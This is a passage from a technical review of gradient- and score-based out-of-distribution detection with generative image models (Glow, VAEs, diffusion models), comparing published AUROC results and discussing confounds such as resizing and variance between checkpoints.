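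2. Do this for held-out familiar data, and record the mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ of $\log f_j$.
3. For a test input, add up how improbable each layer's value is under a Gaussian with that mean and variance:

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\frac{(\log f_j(x)-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma_j^2)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the number of layers, and a high $S$ suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. Multiplying $f_j$ by a constant shifts $\log f_j$ and $\mu_j$ equally, so the unknown constant in each layer's approximation cancels and doesn't need to be estimated.

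The squared term flags gradients that are too small or too large. This departs from the original intuition that unfamiliar data have larger gradients, but it protects the method against the failure of the plain norm. With a Glow model trained on SVHN, the method detects CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.966.

The sum treats the layers as independent, but neighbouring layers have strongly correlated norms, although the correlation fades quickly with distance. The sum therefore counts a deviation shared by many neighbouring layers many times. Dauncey and colleagues also tried converting each layer's value into a p-value and combining the p-values with Fisher's method, which lowered the average AUROC for Glow from 0.852 to 0.790. Almost half of that drop comes from one pair, ImageNet32 against traffic signs, where the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.448.

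The paper compares the detector with the typicality test on all 20 ordered pairs of five datasets, which is unusually thorough for this field. The table shows single-image AUROCs for eight of the pairs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Glow: typicality | Glow: layer-wise | Diffusion: typicality | Diffusion: layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.466 | 0.853 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.697 | 0.964 |
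| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.557 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.341 | 0.566 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.576 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.284 | 0.357 |

For Glow, the layer-wise norms outperform typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs and raise the average AUROC from 0.726 to 0.852. For the diffusion model, they do better on only 10 pairs, and their average is 0.726 against 0.704 for typicality. Their AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 0.557, where typicality reaches 0.901, and this is a serious weakness because the pair is the best-known case of the paradox. Dauncey and colleagues suspect that the method has too few layers to use in the diffusion model, which has 276 where their Glow has 1,353. They also took the gradient of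 only one term of the likelihood bound, the one with the least noise. On batches of five images, using a noisier term raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.846 to 0.935, although the least noisy terms were better on average.

Detection is worst for models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector should be expected to separate these two datasets, since no meaningful boundary divides their subjects. That is a fair point about this pair, but it doesn't account for an AUROC of 0.300 on faces.

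Batching improves gradient-based detection far more than likelihood-based detection. With five images at a time, the layer-wise gradient norms of the CIFAR-10 Glow detect faces with an AUROC of 0.953, up from 0.516 with single images, while typicality rises only from 0.368 to 0.474. For the ImageNet32 Glow, the AUROC of the gradient norms rises from 0.300 to 0.851. The method adds the five gradients before taking norms, so any gradient direction the faces share accumulates. The same effect exposed the pair of inputs from the positive corner of a Gaussian.

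On a VAE, the layer-wise norms do little better than guessing, with single-image AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.67. Dauncey and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's poor samples and conclude that detection depends mainly on how well the model fits its data. The paper's results for batches of five on the VAE are identical to those for the diffusion model, probably because of a copying error.

### A replication with partly trained models

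Montazeran and Köthe repeated the layer-wise method on Glow and came to nearly the opposite conclusion about fit. They saved each model at ten points during training and compared one of these checkpoints with the final model after 250 epochs. With a Glow trained on SVHN, the AUROC for CelebA fell from 0.985 after 10 epochs to 0.938 at the end. With one trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN fell from 0.865 after 100 epochs to 0.819. Greyscale models trained on Omniglot reached an AUROC of 1.000 after one epoch.

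The comparison is somewhat biased towards early stopping, because the best of ten checkpoints would tend to beat one final model even if training time made no difference, and the best checkpoint ranged from the 1st epoch to the 150th. The earlier checkpoint also did worse in some cases, such as CIFAR-10 against ImageNet32, where it scored 0.589 and the final one 0.700. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a better fit makes gradients informative. Montazeran and Köthe suggest that the method relies on low-level features such as textures and dominant colours, which a model learns early.

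Some of Montazeran and Köthe's results differ greatly from the original ones. With a Glow trained on ImageNet32, Dauncey and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.300 for CelebA and 0.438 for CIFAR-10. Montazeran and Köthe report 0.9998 and 0.9996 for the same pairs, using the same formula and type of model. Near-perfect separation of ImageNet32 from CIFAR-10 is suspicious, since both consist of small photographs of everyday things, and the reverse pair reaches only 0.700. A difference in how the two datasets were shrunk or stored could explain it. Montazeran and Köthe also fitted the Gaussians on the same test split from which they drew the familiar images for evaluation, which can make those images look more typical than they should. Neither explanation has been checked.

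Nobody has compared the three detectors on the same models, and Dauncey and colleagues state that they do not claim their detector outperforms the other two. The table lists the published single-image AUROCs for Glow, so part of each difference may come from the models rather than the detectors.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | ROSE | Score and typicality combined | Layer-wise, Dauncey and colleagues | Layer-wise, Montazeran and Köthe |
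|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.940 | 0.861–0.868 | 0.875 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.694 | 0.482–0.939 | 0.516 | 0.414 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.562 | 0.860–0.884 | – | 0.955 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.988–0.991 | 0.966 | 0.924 |

No method performs best on every pair, and the wide range for CelebA comes mostly from how Bergamin and colleagues resized the faces. More recent detectors tend not to use parameter gradients. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) uses a diffusion model's input score and its derivatives, and Bomatter and colleagues test the latent noise of a flow.

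### Whether the gradients are necessary

Researchers used gradients for detection before anyone connected them with Rao's test. In *GEE*, Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained a VAE on records of network traffic and used gradients as "fingerprints" to identify and explain attacks. According to Dauncey and colleagues, the method compares a test gradient with the gradients of labelled attacks, so it needs examples of the attacks it should detect.

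In *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) used the gradient's direction instead of its length. Their detector, GradCon, measures how much the direction of a test image's gradient differs from that of the average training gradient, and adds the reconstruction error. Dauncey and colleagues doubt that direction is reliable, because a well-trained model's average gradient should be close to zero, which would make its direction mostly noise. However, the effect of subtracting the mean in Bergamin and colleagues' experiment suggests that real models may not be that close to an optimum, in which case the direction could carry information.

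The sharpest doubts come from work on classifiers. Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed GradNorm, which measures the gradient of a loss that pulls the classifier's prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. For the last layer, the norm of this gradient is proportional to a product of two simple quantities:

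$$\text{GradNorm}(x) \;\propto\; \|h\|_1 \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{C}\left|\frac1C - p_k\right| .$$

Here $h$ is the input to the last layer, $C$ is the number of classes and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Neither factor requires a backward pass. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) tested the factors separately on the six ordered pairs of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 0.906, and the sum over classes alone averaged 0.935. The best of the paper's gradient-based variants reached 0.926. Extending GradNorm from the last layer to the whole network lowered its average to 0.892, which weakens the case for the theory that unfamiliar inputs stand out because the network would have to change a lot to learn them.

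These results don't transfer directly, since an unconditional generative model has no class probabilities. But the same kind of decomposition exists. For one input to a fully connected layer, the weight gradient is $h\delta^\top$, so its squared norm is exactly

$$f_j = \|h\|^2\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

(In a convolutional layer, the gradient is a sum of such products over positions, so its norm doesn't generally factor this way.) A layer's gradient norm could therefore be unusual only because its activations are unusual, and computing activations takes only a forward pass. Kwon and colleagues compared gradients with activations and found gradients more effective for their VAE-type models. The experiments with ROSE, the combined test and the layer-wise norms compare these methods only with other detectors. Running the layer-wise method on $\|h\|^2$ alone would take little compute and would show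 how much the backward pass adds.

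## The gradient with respect to the input

The input score, $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)$, has far fewer components than the parameter score, and a diffusion model computes it in a single forward pass. Its norm measures how steeply the log-density changes around an image.

### Steepness as a sign of missing mass

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed this length as a way to tell density from probability mass. A model can give an image high density and still almost never generate it, if the density all around the image is very low. The density then has to fall quickly on the way out, so the gradient near the image should be long. An image in a region with real mass has neighbours of similar density, and its gradient should be short. Their detection statistic, which they call approximate mass, is

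$$s(x) = -\left\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\right\|,$$

and a low value marks the input as out-of-distribution.

They had energy-based models in mind. Such a model defines a density through an energy function $E_\theta$, which can be any network that outputs one number:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{-E_\theta(x)}}{Z(\theta)} .$$

Nobody can compute the normalizing constant $Z(\theta)$ for images, but it doesn't depend on $x$, so it drops out of the input score. Grathwohl and colleagues' model, JEM, turns a classifier into an energy-based model, so it learns from class labels as well as images. A classifier computes one number $f_k(x)$ per class, and adding the same amount to all these numbers doesn't change its predictions. JEM uses their overall level to represent density, with $E_\theta(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$.

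The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. IGEBM is an earlier energy-based model, and the last column uses interpolations between CIFAR-10 images.

| Model | Statistic | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Interpolations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | likelihood | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Glow | gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Glow with class labels | likelihood | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
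| Glow with class labels | gradient norm | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| IGEBM | likelihood | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| IGEBM | gradient norm | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| JEM | likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| JEM | gradient norm | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The norm detects OOD data better than the likelihood on every dataset for JEM, but for IGEBM the only large gain is on SVHN. JEM's 0.82 on CIFAR-100 is high for a near-OOD pair, though training on labels probably explains part of this, since JEM's highest class probability reaches 0.87. *Non-Generative Energy Based Models* (2023) added the norm to the training loss of another energy-based model and again found that the norm detected unfamiliar data better than the likelihood did. Chali and colleagues brought the idea back to normalizing flows the same year.

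Glow's score of 0.95 on SVHN does not carry over to the rest of the row. Grathwohl and colleagues found that in models with a tractable likelihood, images with high likelihood tend to have long gradients, so flagging long gradients is close to flagging high likelihood. That works for SVHN, because the model gives it higher likelihood than in-distribution data, but fails for CelebA, which doesn't have this reversal.

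Image smoothness may link the norm of the input gradient to the likelihood, as it may for the norm of the parameter score. If Glow's density is narrower around smooth images, it is also higher and steeper there, so the norm would partly measure the same simplicity that makes the likelihood misleading.

### Zero slope at a peak

For a standard Gaussian, the score with respect to the input is $-x$. Its norm is the distance from the origin, so flagging inputs with large gradient norms is equivalent to Bishop's rule. This does not flag the origin, even though nearly all samples in 3,072 dimensions lie about 55.4 away from it.

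The mass argument fails here because it relies on a nonzero slope, and a smooth peak is flat at its top, however narrow it is. At the centre of a Gaussian of width $\varepsilon$, the gradient is zero and only the second derivative, $-1/\varepsilon^2$, measures how quickly the density falls.

One fix is to learn the usual range of norms from familiar data and flag departures in either direction. This flags the origin, where the norm is 0 instead of the normal 55.4. Another is to measure curvature as well as slope, as Barkley's SCOPED does by taking the ratio of the two. Neither fix detects samples from the corner of the Gaussian where all coordinates are positive, because their norms and curvature are ordinary.

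### New coordinates, new input score

The parameter score survives any invertible change of image coordinates, because the determinant in the change-of-variables formula doesn't depend on $\theta$. It does depend on $x$, so the input score changes. Let $t = T(x)$, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of first derivatives of $T$. Differentiating the change-of-variables formula with respect to $t$ gives

$$\nabla_t \log p_{\mathcal T}(t) = J(x)^{-\top}\Big[\nabla_x \log p_{\mathcal X}(x) - \nabla_x\log|\det J(x)|\Big].$$

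The second term in the brackets moves the points where the gradient is zero, and the matrix in front stretches or shrinks the result.

Take a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and the map $t = e^x$. The input score changes from $-x$ to $-(x+1)e^{-x}$.

| $x$ | Gradient length, original coordinates | Gradient length, new coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.41 |

The point that had the shortest gradient now has the longest. Le Lan and Dinh's map to a uniform distribution makes the input score zero everywhere.

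A linear map has a constant determinant, so the extra term vanishes, but the norm can still change. For example, doubling the scale of the blue channel halves the blue entries of the gradient, which can change how images rank by norm. Only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve the norm. Rescaling all pixel values uniformly changes every norm by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A detector based on the input score therefore depends on the convention that a brightness change of one level counts equally in every pixel and colour channel.

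### Learning the input score from noise

A network can't learn the input score of photographs from examples of correct answers, because nobody knows the density of photographs. Denoising score matching gets round this by adding noise. Take a clean image $x$, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and call the result $\tilde x$. The density of $\tilde x$ *given* $x$ is a known Gaussian, with the score $-(\tilde x - x)/\sigma^2$. The network $s_\theta$ learns to predict this from the noisy image alone, by minimising

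$$\mathbb{E}\left\| s_\theta(\tilde x,\sigma) + \frac{\tilde x - x}{\sigma^2}\right\|^2 .$$

Many clean images could have produced the same $\tilde x$, and under a squared error the best prediction is the average of the targets. That average turns out to be the score of the noisy data as a whole. Their density is $q_\sigma(\tilde x) = \int p(x)\,q_\sigma(\tilde x\mid x)\,dx$. Differentiating under the integral and dividing by $q_\sigma(\tilde x)$ gives

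$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\log q_\sigma(\tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde x]-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score points from the noisy image to the average of the clean images it might have come from, so learning to remove noise and learning the input score are the same task. The network learns the score of the blurred distribution $q_\sigma$, which approaches the score of the original data distribution as $\sigma$ shrinks. Because $\sigma$ is an input to the network, one network can learn the score at every noise level, as diffusion models already do.

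### Ten norms per image

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first tried the norm of the score at the lowest noise level, where the learned score should be closest to the true one. With a network trained on FashionMNIST, this norm separated CIFAR-10 from FashionMNIST but was roughly the same for MNIST as for FashionMNIST.

A one-dimensional toy distribution shows why the gradient can miss outliers. Most of the data lie around 10, the region around 30 is nearly empty, and a small separate bump sits at 50. The density is almost flat at the top of the bump, so an outlier there has a small gradient. Smoothing the distribution with noise of standard deviation 10 only flattens the bump. With a standard deviation of 20, the smoothed density rises from the bump towards the main group, which gives the outliers there large gradients. But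 noise this strong also makes the points around 30 overlap with in-distribution points, so no single noise level detects both kinds of outlier.

So Mahmood and colleagues use ten levels, from $\sigma = 1$ down to $0.01$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. Each image becomes a vector of ten norms,

$$\big(\|s_\theta(x,\sigma_1)\|,\dots,\|s_\theta(x,\sigma_{10})\|\big),$$

with each norm scaled by its noise level. A second, much smaller model learns where the vectors of the training images lie. They tried a Gaussian mixture, a small flow, and the distance to the nearest training vectors. An image whose vector falls outside the usual region counts as out-of-distribution, whether its norms are too long or too short.

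On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the three versions reached AUROCs of 0.955, 0.967 and 0.991 without tuning on unfamiliar data. Layer-wise parameter gradients had reached 0.557 on this pair in Dauncey and colleagues' diffusion model. Swapping the datasets gave 0.970 to 0.976, so the method doesn't depend on which dataset has the longer gradients. FashionMNIST against MNIST was harder, with AUROCs of 0.826, 0.821 and 0.693.

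Other results are so high that they may partly reflect how the images were produced. Detection of three collections of scenes and objects was perfect or nearly so (0.999 to 1.000), but those images had been cropped or shrunk from larger ones, which can leave traces unrelated to their content. In a medical test, the familiar data were brain scans of children aged 9 to 11. The mixture version detected one-year-olds with an AUROC of 0.999 and six-year-olds with 0.950. The younger children came from a different study, so scanner differences may have helped, but the lower score for six-year-olds, who are closer in age to the familiar group, suggests that differences in the brains mattered too. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) applies the same idea to patches to locate anomalies within an image.

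Each of the ten norms, multiplied by $\sigma^2$, is the distance between the image and the network's denoised version of it, so it measures how much detail the network would remove as noise. An image with a plain background has little detail to remove. The vector of norms may therefore describe texture at ten scales, which would explain why it separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 so well. A good control would be to fit the same small model to ten simple measures of blur and contrast.

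### DiffPath: one diffusion model for every dataset

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, asked whether the network has to be trained on the in-distribution data. Their detector, DiffPath, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet or CelebA without retraining it. It uses the in-distribution data only to fit a small density model at the end.

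DiffPath follows an image in ten steps along the deterministic path that turns it into noise. At each step the network outputs $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, the input score multiplied by $-\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. In suitable coordinates this output is the velocity along the path, so its length is the rate of change. The difference between successive outputs approximates the curvature. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with the model trained on ImageNet, the lengths alone gave an AUROC of 0.856 and the differences alone gave 0.965. The likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave 0.091.

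A theorem motivates this by showing that the KL divergence between two distributions equals a weighted sum, over the path, of the squared distance between their scores. But that distance is the length of the *difference* between two scores, while DiffPath measures the length of each score. Two scores of equal length can point in opposite directions. Heng and colleagues found such a case when they inverted the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, where the length of the change between steps had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Their final version therefore keeps the signs. It sums the first, second and third powers of the entries of $\epsilon_\theta$ and of its change between steps, then fits a Gaussian mixture to the resulting six numbers per image. On the inverted images, this reaches an AUROC of 0.994.

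The most informative experiment varied the data behind the diffusion model and left everything else alone.

| Diffusion model trained on | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.604 | 0.484 | 0.853 |
| SVHN | 0.742 | 0.579 | 0.482 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.580 | 0.502 | 0.850 |
| CelebA | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.897 | 0.931 |
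| nothing (random weights) | 0.338 | 0.538 | 0.426 | 0.501 |

Training matters, but the choice of training set matters surprisingly little, with one exception. Only the model trained on CelebA separates CelebA faces from CIFAR-10, and in that test CelebA is the out-of-distribution dataset, so the model was trained on the data it was supposed to help detect. On the near-OOD pair, no trained model does much better than one with random weights.

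Heng and colleagues also showed that resizing images can distort the benchmark results. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images and shrinking the CelebA images to that size blurs only the CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA is 0.999. Shrinking the CelebA images to 32 by 32 first, so that both sets go through the same enlargement, lowers the AUROC to 0.502.

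DiffPath averaged 0.607 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with small images) as the unfamiliar data. A nearest-neighbour method using the features of a classifier trained with labels reached 0.907.

### EigenScore: how many clean images fit

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, found that score norms overlap almost completely for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that SVHN's norms are *shorter* than CIFAR-10's. In Glow they were longer. They turned to the second derivative instead. For an image $x_t$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$, let $D(x_t)$ be the denoised image. The covariance of the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$ is then

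$$\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2\big(I + \sigma_t^2\,\nabla^2\log p(x_t)\big) = \sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(x_t).$$

This covariance is small when the clean image is nearly certain, and large along the directions in which plausible clean images differ widely. EigenScore sums its largest eigenvalues, usually three, at several noise levels, standardizes the sum at each level using training images, and treats a high total as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution. To avoid forming the full matrix, it shifts the noisy image slightly back and forth along a direction, measures how the denoised image changes, and repeats this until it finds the directions that produce the largest changes.

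Strong noise hides the signal EigenScore uses, because all eigenvalues then approach $\sigma_t^2$ for every image. EigenScore also can't distinguish inputs where the log-density has the same curvature. Under a Gaussian model the curvature is the same everywhere, so every input gets the same eigenvalues, however far it lies from the data.

EigenScore's best result is on a near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is 0.884 and no other detector in the comparison exceeds 0.618. The AUROC drops to 0.652 when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution data. EigenScore stands out less on far-OOD pairs: for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC is 0.825, while DDPM-OOD, a detector based on reconstruction, reaches 0.944.

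The average over twelve pairs is 0.869, but Shoushtari and colleagues used a validation set to choose the noise levels and the averaging method. With five fixed levels, the average is 0.834, and the result for CIFAR-100 against CelebA drops from 0.700 to 0.448. The eigenvalues still improve on the plain denoising error, which averages 0.652 under the same fixed settings.

In the theory behind EigenScore, Shoushtari and colleagues argue that denoising error, and with it the covariance, must on average be larger for unfamiliar data. But they show only that a denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 does worse on house numbers than a denoiser trained on house numbers would. This doesn't imply that it does worse on house numbers than on CIFAR-10, which is what a detector needs.

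### GEPC: flipping the image and flipping back

*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the score respects symmetries. If a distribution doesn't change when all its images are flipped, then flipping an image flips its score. This is the coordinate formula for a map that preserves lengths. A trained network should roughly obey this rule on familiar data, where the training loss enforces it, but may break it elsewhere.

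GEPC adds noise to the image, applies a transformation $P_g$, computes the score, reverses the transformation and compares the result with the score of the untransformed image:

$$R_t(x_t,g) = \big\|P_g^{-1}s_\theta(P_g x_t,t) - s_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 .$$

The transformations are the identity, two flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, and one-pixel shifts. GEPC averages over them, divides by the squared length of the score, and compares the result with its usual range on familiar images. It uses the noise levels at which the values for familiar images are most stable, so tuning requires no unfamiliar data.

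To show the advantage over the norm, Rouzoumka and colleagues use a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. The average squared norm of its score is $D/\sigma^2$ wherever the mean lies. With the transformation $x \mapsto -x$ and the identity, the average of $R$ is $2\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^4$, so it changes when the mean shifts away from zero. But this compares two *models*, each with its own score. A detector has to compare inputs under one model, and here $R$ doesn't depend on the input. Any difference between inputs would come from the division by the squared norm.

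The experiments on real images used one diffusion model trained on CelebA. The AUROC was 0.842 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.554 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and 0.999 or 1.00 for every pair that included CelebA. The theory's success on faces is surprising, because faces are not symmetric under rotation or vertical flips.

### DUO: reconstruction and feature sensitivity

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, supply what the EigenScore argument lacked. Let $p$ be the familiar distribution and $q$ the unfamiliar one, and let $V_p$ and $V_q$ be the average errors when each has its own ideal denoiser. If one uses the familiar denoiser $D_p$ on both, the unfamiliar data's average error exceeds the familiar data's by

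$$\Delta = (V_q - V_p) + \mathbb{E}_q\big\|D_q(x_t)-D_p(x_t)\big\|^2 .$$

The second term is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser, and it can't be negative. The first is negative whenever the unfamiliar images are easier to denoise, and it can outweigh the second. With models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the second term offset only 18% to 51% of the first, so SVHN images had the lower error even under the wrong denoiser. The likelihood paradox therefore also appears in denoising error, a quantity that contains no density.

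Javid and colleagues prove that the covariance can rank familiar and unfamiliar data correctly even when the error doesn't. In their example, familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data lie halfway between them. In a one-dimensional version, familiar inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and unfamiliar inputs are always 0. The ideal denoiser for familiar data is then $\tanh(\tilde x/\sigma^2)$, and the variance of the clean value given the noisy input $\tilde x$ is $1-\tanh^2(\tilde x/\sigma^2)$.

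| Noise $\sigma$ | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | Variance, familiar | Variance, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Under strong noise the denoiser can't distinguish −1 from 1 and outputs a value near 0, which happens to be right for the unfamiliar data. The variance orders the familiar and unfamiliar data correctly in every row, but the difference shrinks to 0.03 at $\sigma = 2$, where reconstruction fails worst.

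DUO combines the two kinds of evidence:

1. Measure the denoising error at several noise levels.
2. Move the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and record how an intermediate layer of the network responds. Add up the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these responses.
3. Choose the layer that best separates familiar images from rotated or upside-down copies of themselves, and the three noise levels at which its response is most stable.
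4. Standardize both numbers on familiar images and add them, with a weight also chosen on familiar images.

DUO's average AUROC over twelve pairs is 0.897, against 0.838 for EigenScore. Most of the gain is on far-OOD data, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.986, up from 0.810). DUO scores 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly below EigenScore's 0.880, and 0.657 for the reverse pair. With TinyImageNet included, the near-OOD average rises from 0.794 to 0.835. DUO is also much faster, taking 0.28 seconds per image instead of 9.48.

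This success is only partly evidence for the input score. The denoising error depends directly on that score, but the response of an intermediate layer isn't a derivative of any log-density. On the SVHN pairs, Javid and colleagues found that the responses of intermediate layers distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones, while the response at the network's output, which EigenScore relies on, was about the same for unfamiliar images or lower.

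### Faces, baselines and reruns

Published averages mix pairs that the diffusion model's training data made easy with pairs that it didn't, so the table separates them. "Without faces" is the average over four pairs, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as familiar data, each tested against the other and against CIFAR-100. "With faces" is the average over five pairs that include CelebA. Each detector's figures come from the paper that introduced it, except those for the ten norms, which come from Heng and colleagues, and those for SCOPED, which come from Rouzoumka and colleagues.

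| Detector | Diffusion model trained on | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Without faces | With faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten norms | familiar data | 0.957 | 0.615 | 0.882 | 0.966 |
| DiffPath | ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.580 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| DiffPath | CelebA | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.848 | 0.974 |
| SCOPED | CelebA | 0.814 | 0.477 | 0.805 | 0.963 |
| GEPC | CelebA | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.793 | 1.000 |
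| EigenScore | familiar data | 0.825 | 0.884 | 0.920 | 0.938 |
| DUO | familiar data | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.963 | 0.974 |

The three detectors that use a CelebA model do far better on pairs with faces. On the other pairs, the plain norms from 2020 do better than all three, but they use a diffusion model trained on the familiar data, so the model may account for part of that lead. GEPC's table lists the ten norms and several other baselines as if they had used the CelebA model, but the numbers come from Heng and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each familiar dataset.

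Much of the lead that EigenScore and DUO have comes from CIFAR-100. The two papers share an author, so DUO's figure of 0.880 for EigenScore isn't an independent replication, and the weak result on the reverse pair is a reason to run one. Neither comparison includes the ten norms, which had the best average in Heng and colleagues' tests.

The TinyImageNet results also need checking. In EigenScore's comparison, DiffPath separates CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 0.993. Heng and colleagues' own test of DiffPath gives 0.580 for CIFAR-100 and an average of 0.607 across CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which implies only about 0.63 for TinyImageNet. The two tests used different diffusion models, but resizing seems a likelier explanation for a gap this large. If so, it may also have inflated EigenScore's 0.973 on the same pair.

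Methods tend to score lower as baselines in a competing paper than in their own. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DiffPath scores 0.910 in its own paper and 0.729 in DUO's. SCOPED falls from 0.814 to 0.658 and GEPC from 0.842 to 0.750. For SVHN against CelebA, DiffPath falls from 0.979 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing. These drops are larger than most of the improvements the papers report over one another.

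## How far the results carry over to other data and training choices

The same statistic can give very different detection results. Bergamin and colleagues saved a Glow model at two points in its training on CIFAR-10, both with a test likelihood of 3.62 bits per dimension. The score statistic detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.794 at one checkpoint and 0.689 at the other.

### Models with the same likelihood

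The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The first two rows compare checkpoints from one training run, and the last row compares two separately trained models.

| Models | Bits per dimension | Typicality | Score statistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (RMSProp optimiser) | 3.62 | 0.865, 0.853 | 0.794, 0.689 | 0.868, 0.828 |
| Glow (Adam optimiser) | 3.63 | 0.862, 0.856 | 0.766, 0.733 | 0.861, 0.840 |
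| PixelCNN++ | 2.94 | 0.646, 0.650 | 0.641, 0.707 | 0.683, 0.730 |

Typicality hardly changes, while the score statistic shifts by 0.03 to 0.11. One reason may be that the likelihood is flat near its optimum but the gradient isn't. If a Gaussian model's mean is off by 0.1 standard deviations, the average log-likelihood falls by only 0.005 nats, but every gradient changes by 0.1. Two checkpoints with similar likelihoods can therefore have different gradients.

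Retraining from scratch has a similar effect. Across five hierarchical VAEs trained the same way on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the AUROC on SVHN was 0.0008 for the likelihood, 0.003 for typicality and 0.026 for the score statistic. The score statistic's AUROC averaged 0.781 over the five models, compared with 0.734 for the single model in the paper's main results. A difference of 0.05 between two gradient detectors, each tested on one model, could easily be due to chance.

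### How the faces were resized

CelebA photographs are 218 pixels high and 178 wide, so comparing them with CIFAR-10 requires shrinking and cropping them. Bergamin and colleagues did this with three standard interpolation methods, which differ mostly in how sharp the resulting images are. The table gives AUROCs for one Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

| Statistic | Bilinear | Lanczos | Nearest pixel |
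|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.534 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Typicality | 0.393 | 0.622 | 0.888 |
| Gradient norm | 0.562 | 0.443 | 0.535 |
| Score statistic | 0.656 | 0.787 | 0.929 |
| Score and typicality combined | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.939 |

Bishop's rule performs close to chance with bilinear interpolation but works well with nearest-pixel interpolation, where none of the more elaborate detectors does noticeably better. This fits the account of likelihood as a measure of smoothness. Bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which makes faces smoother, while the nearest-pixel method copies single pixels and leaves jagged edges that are hard to predict.

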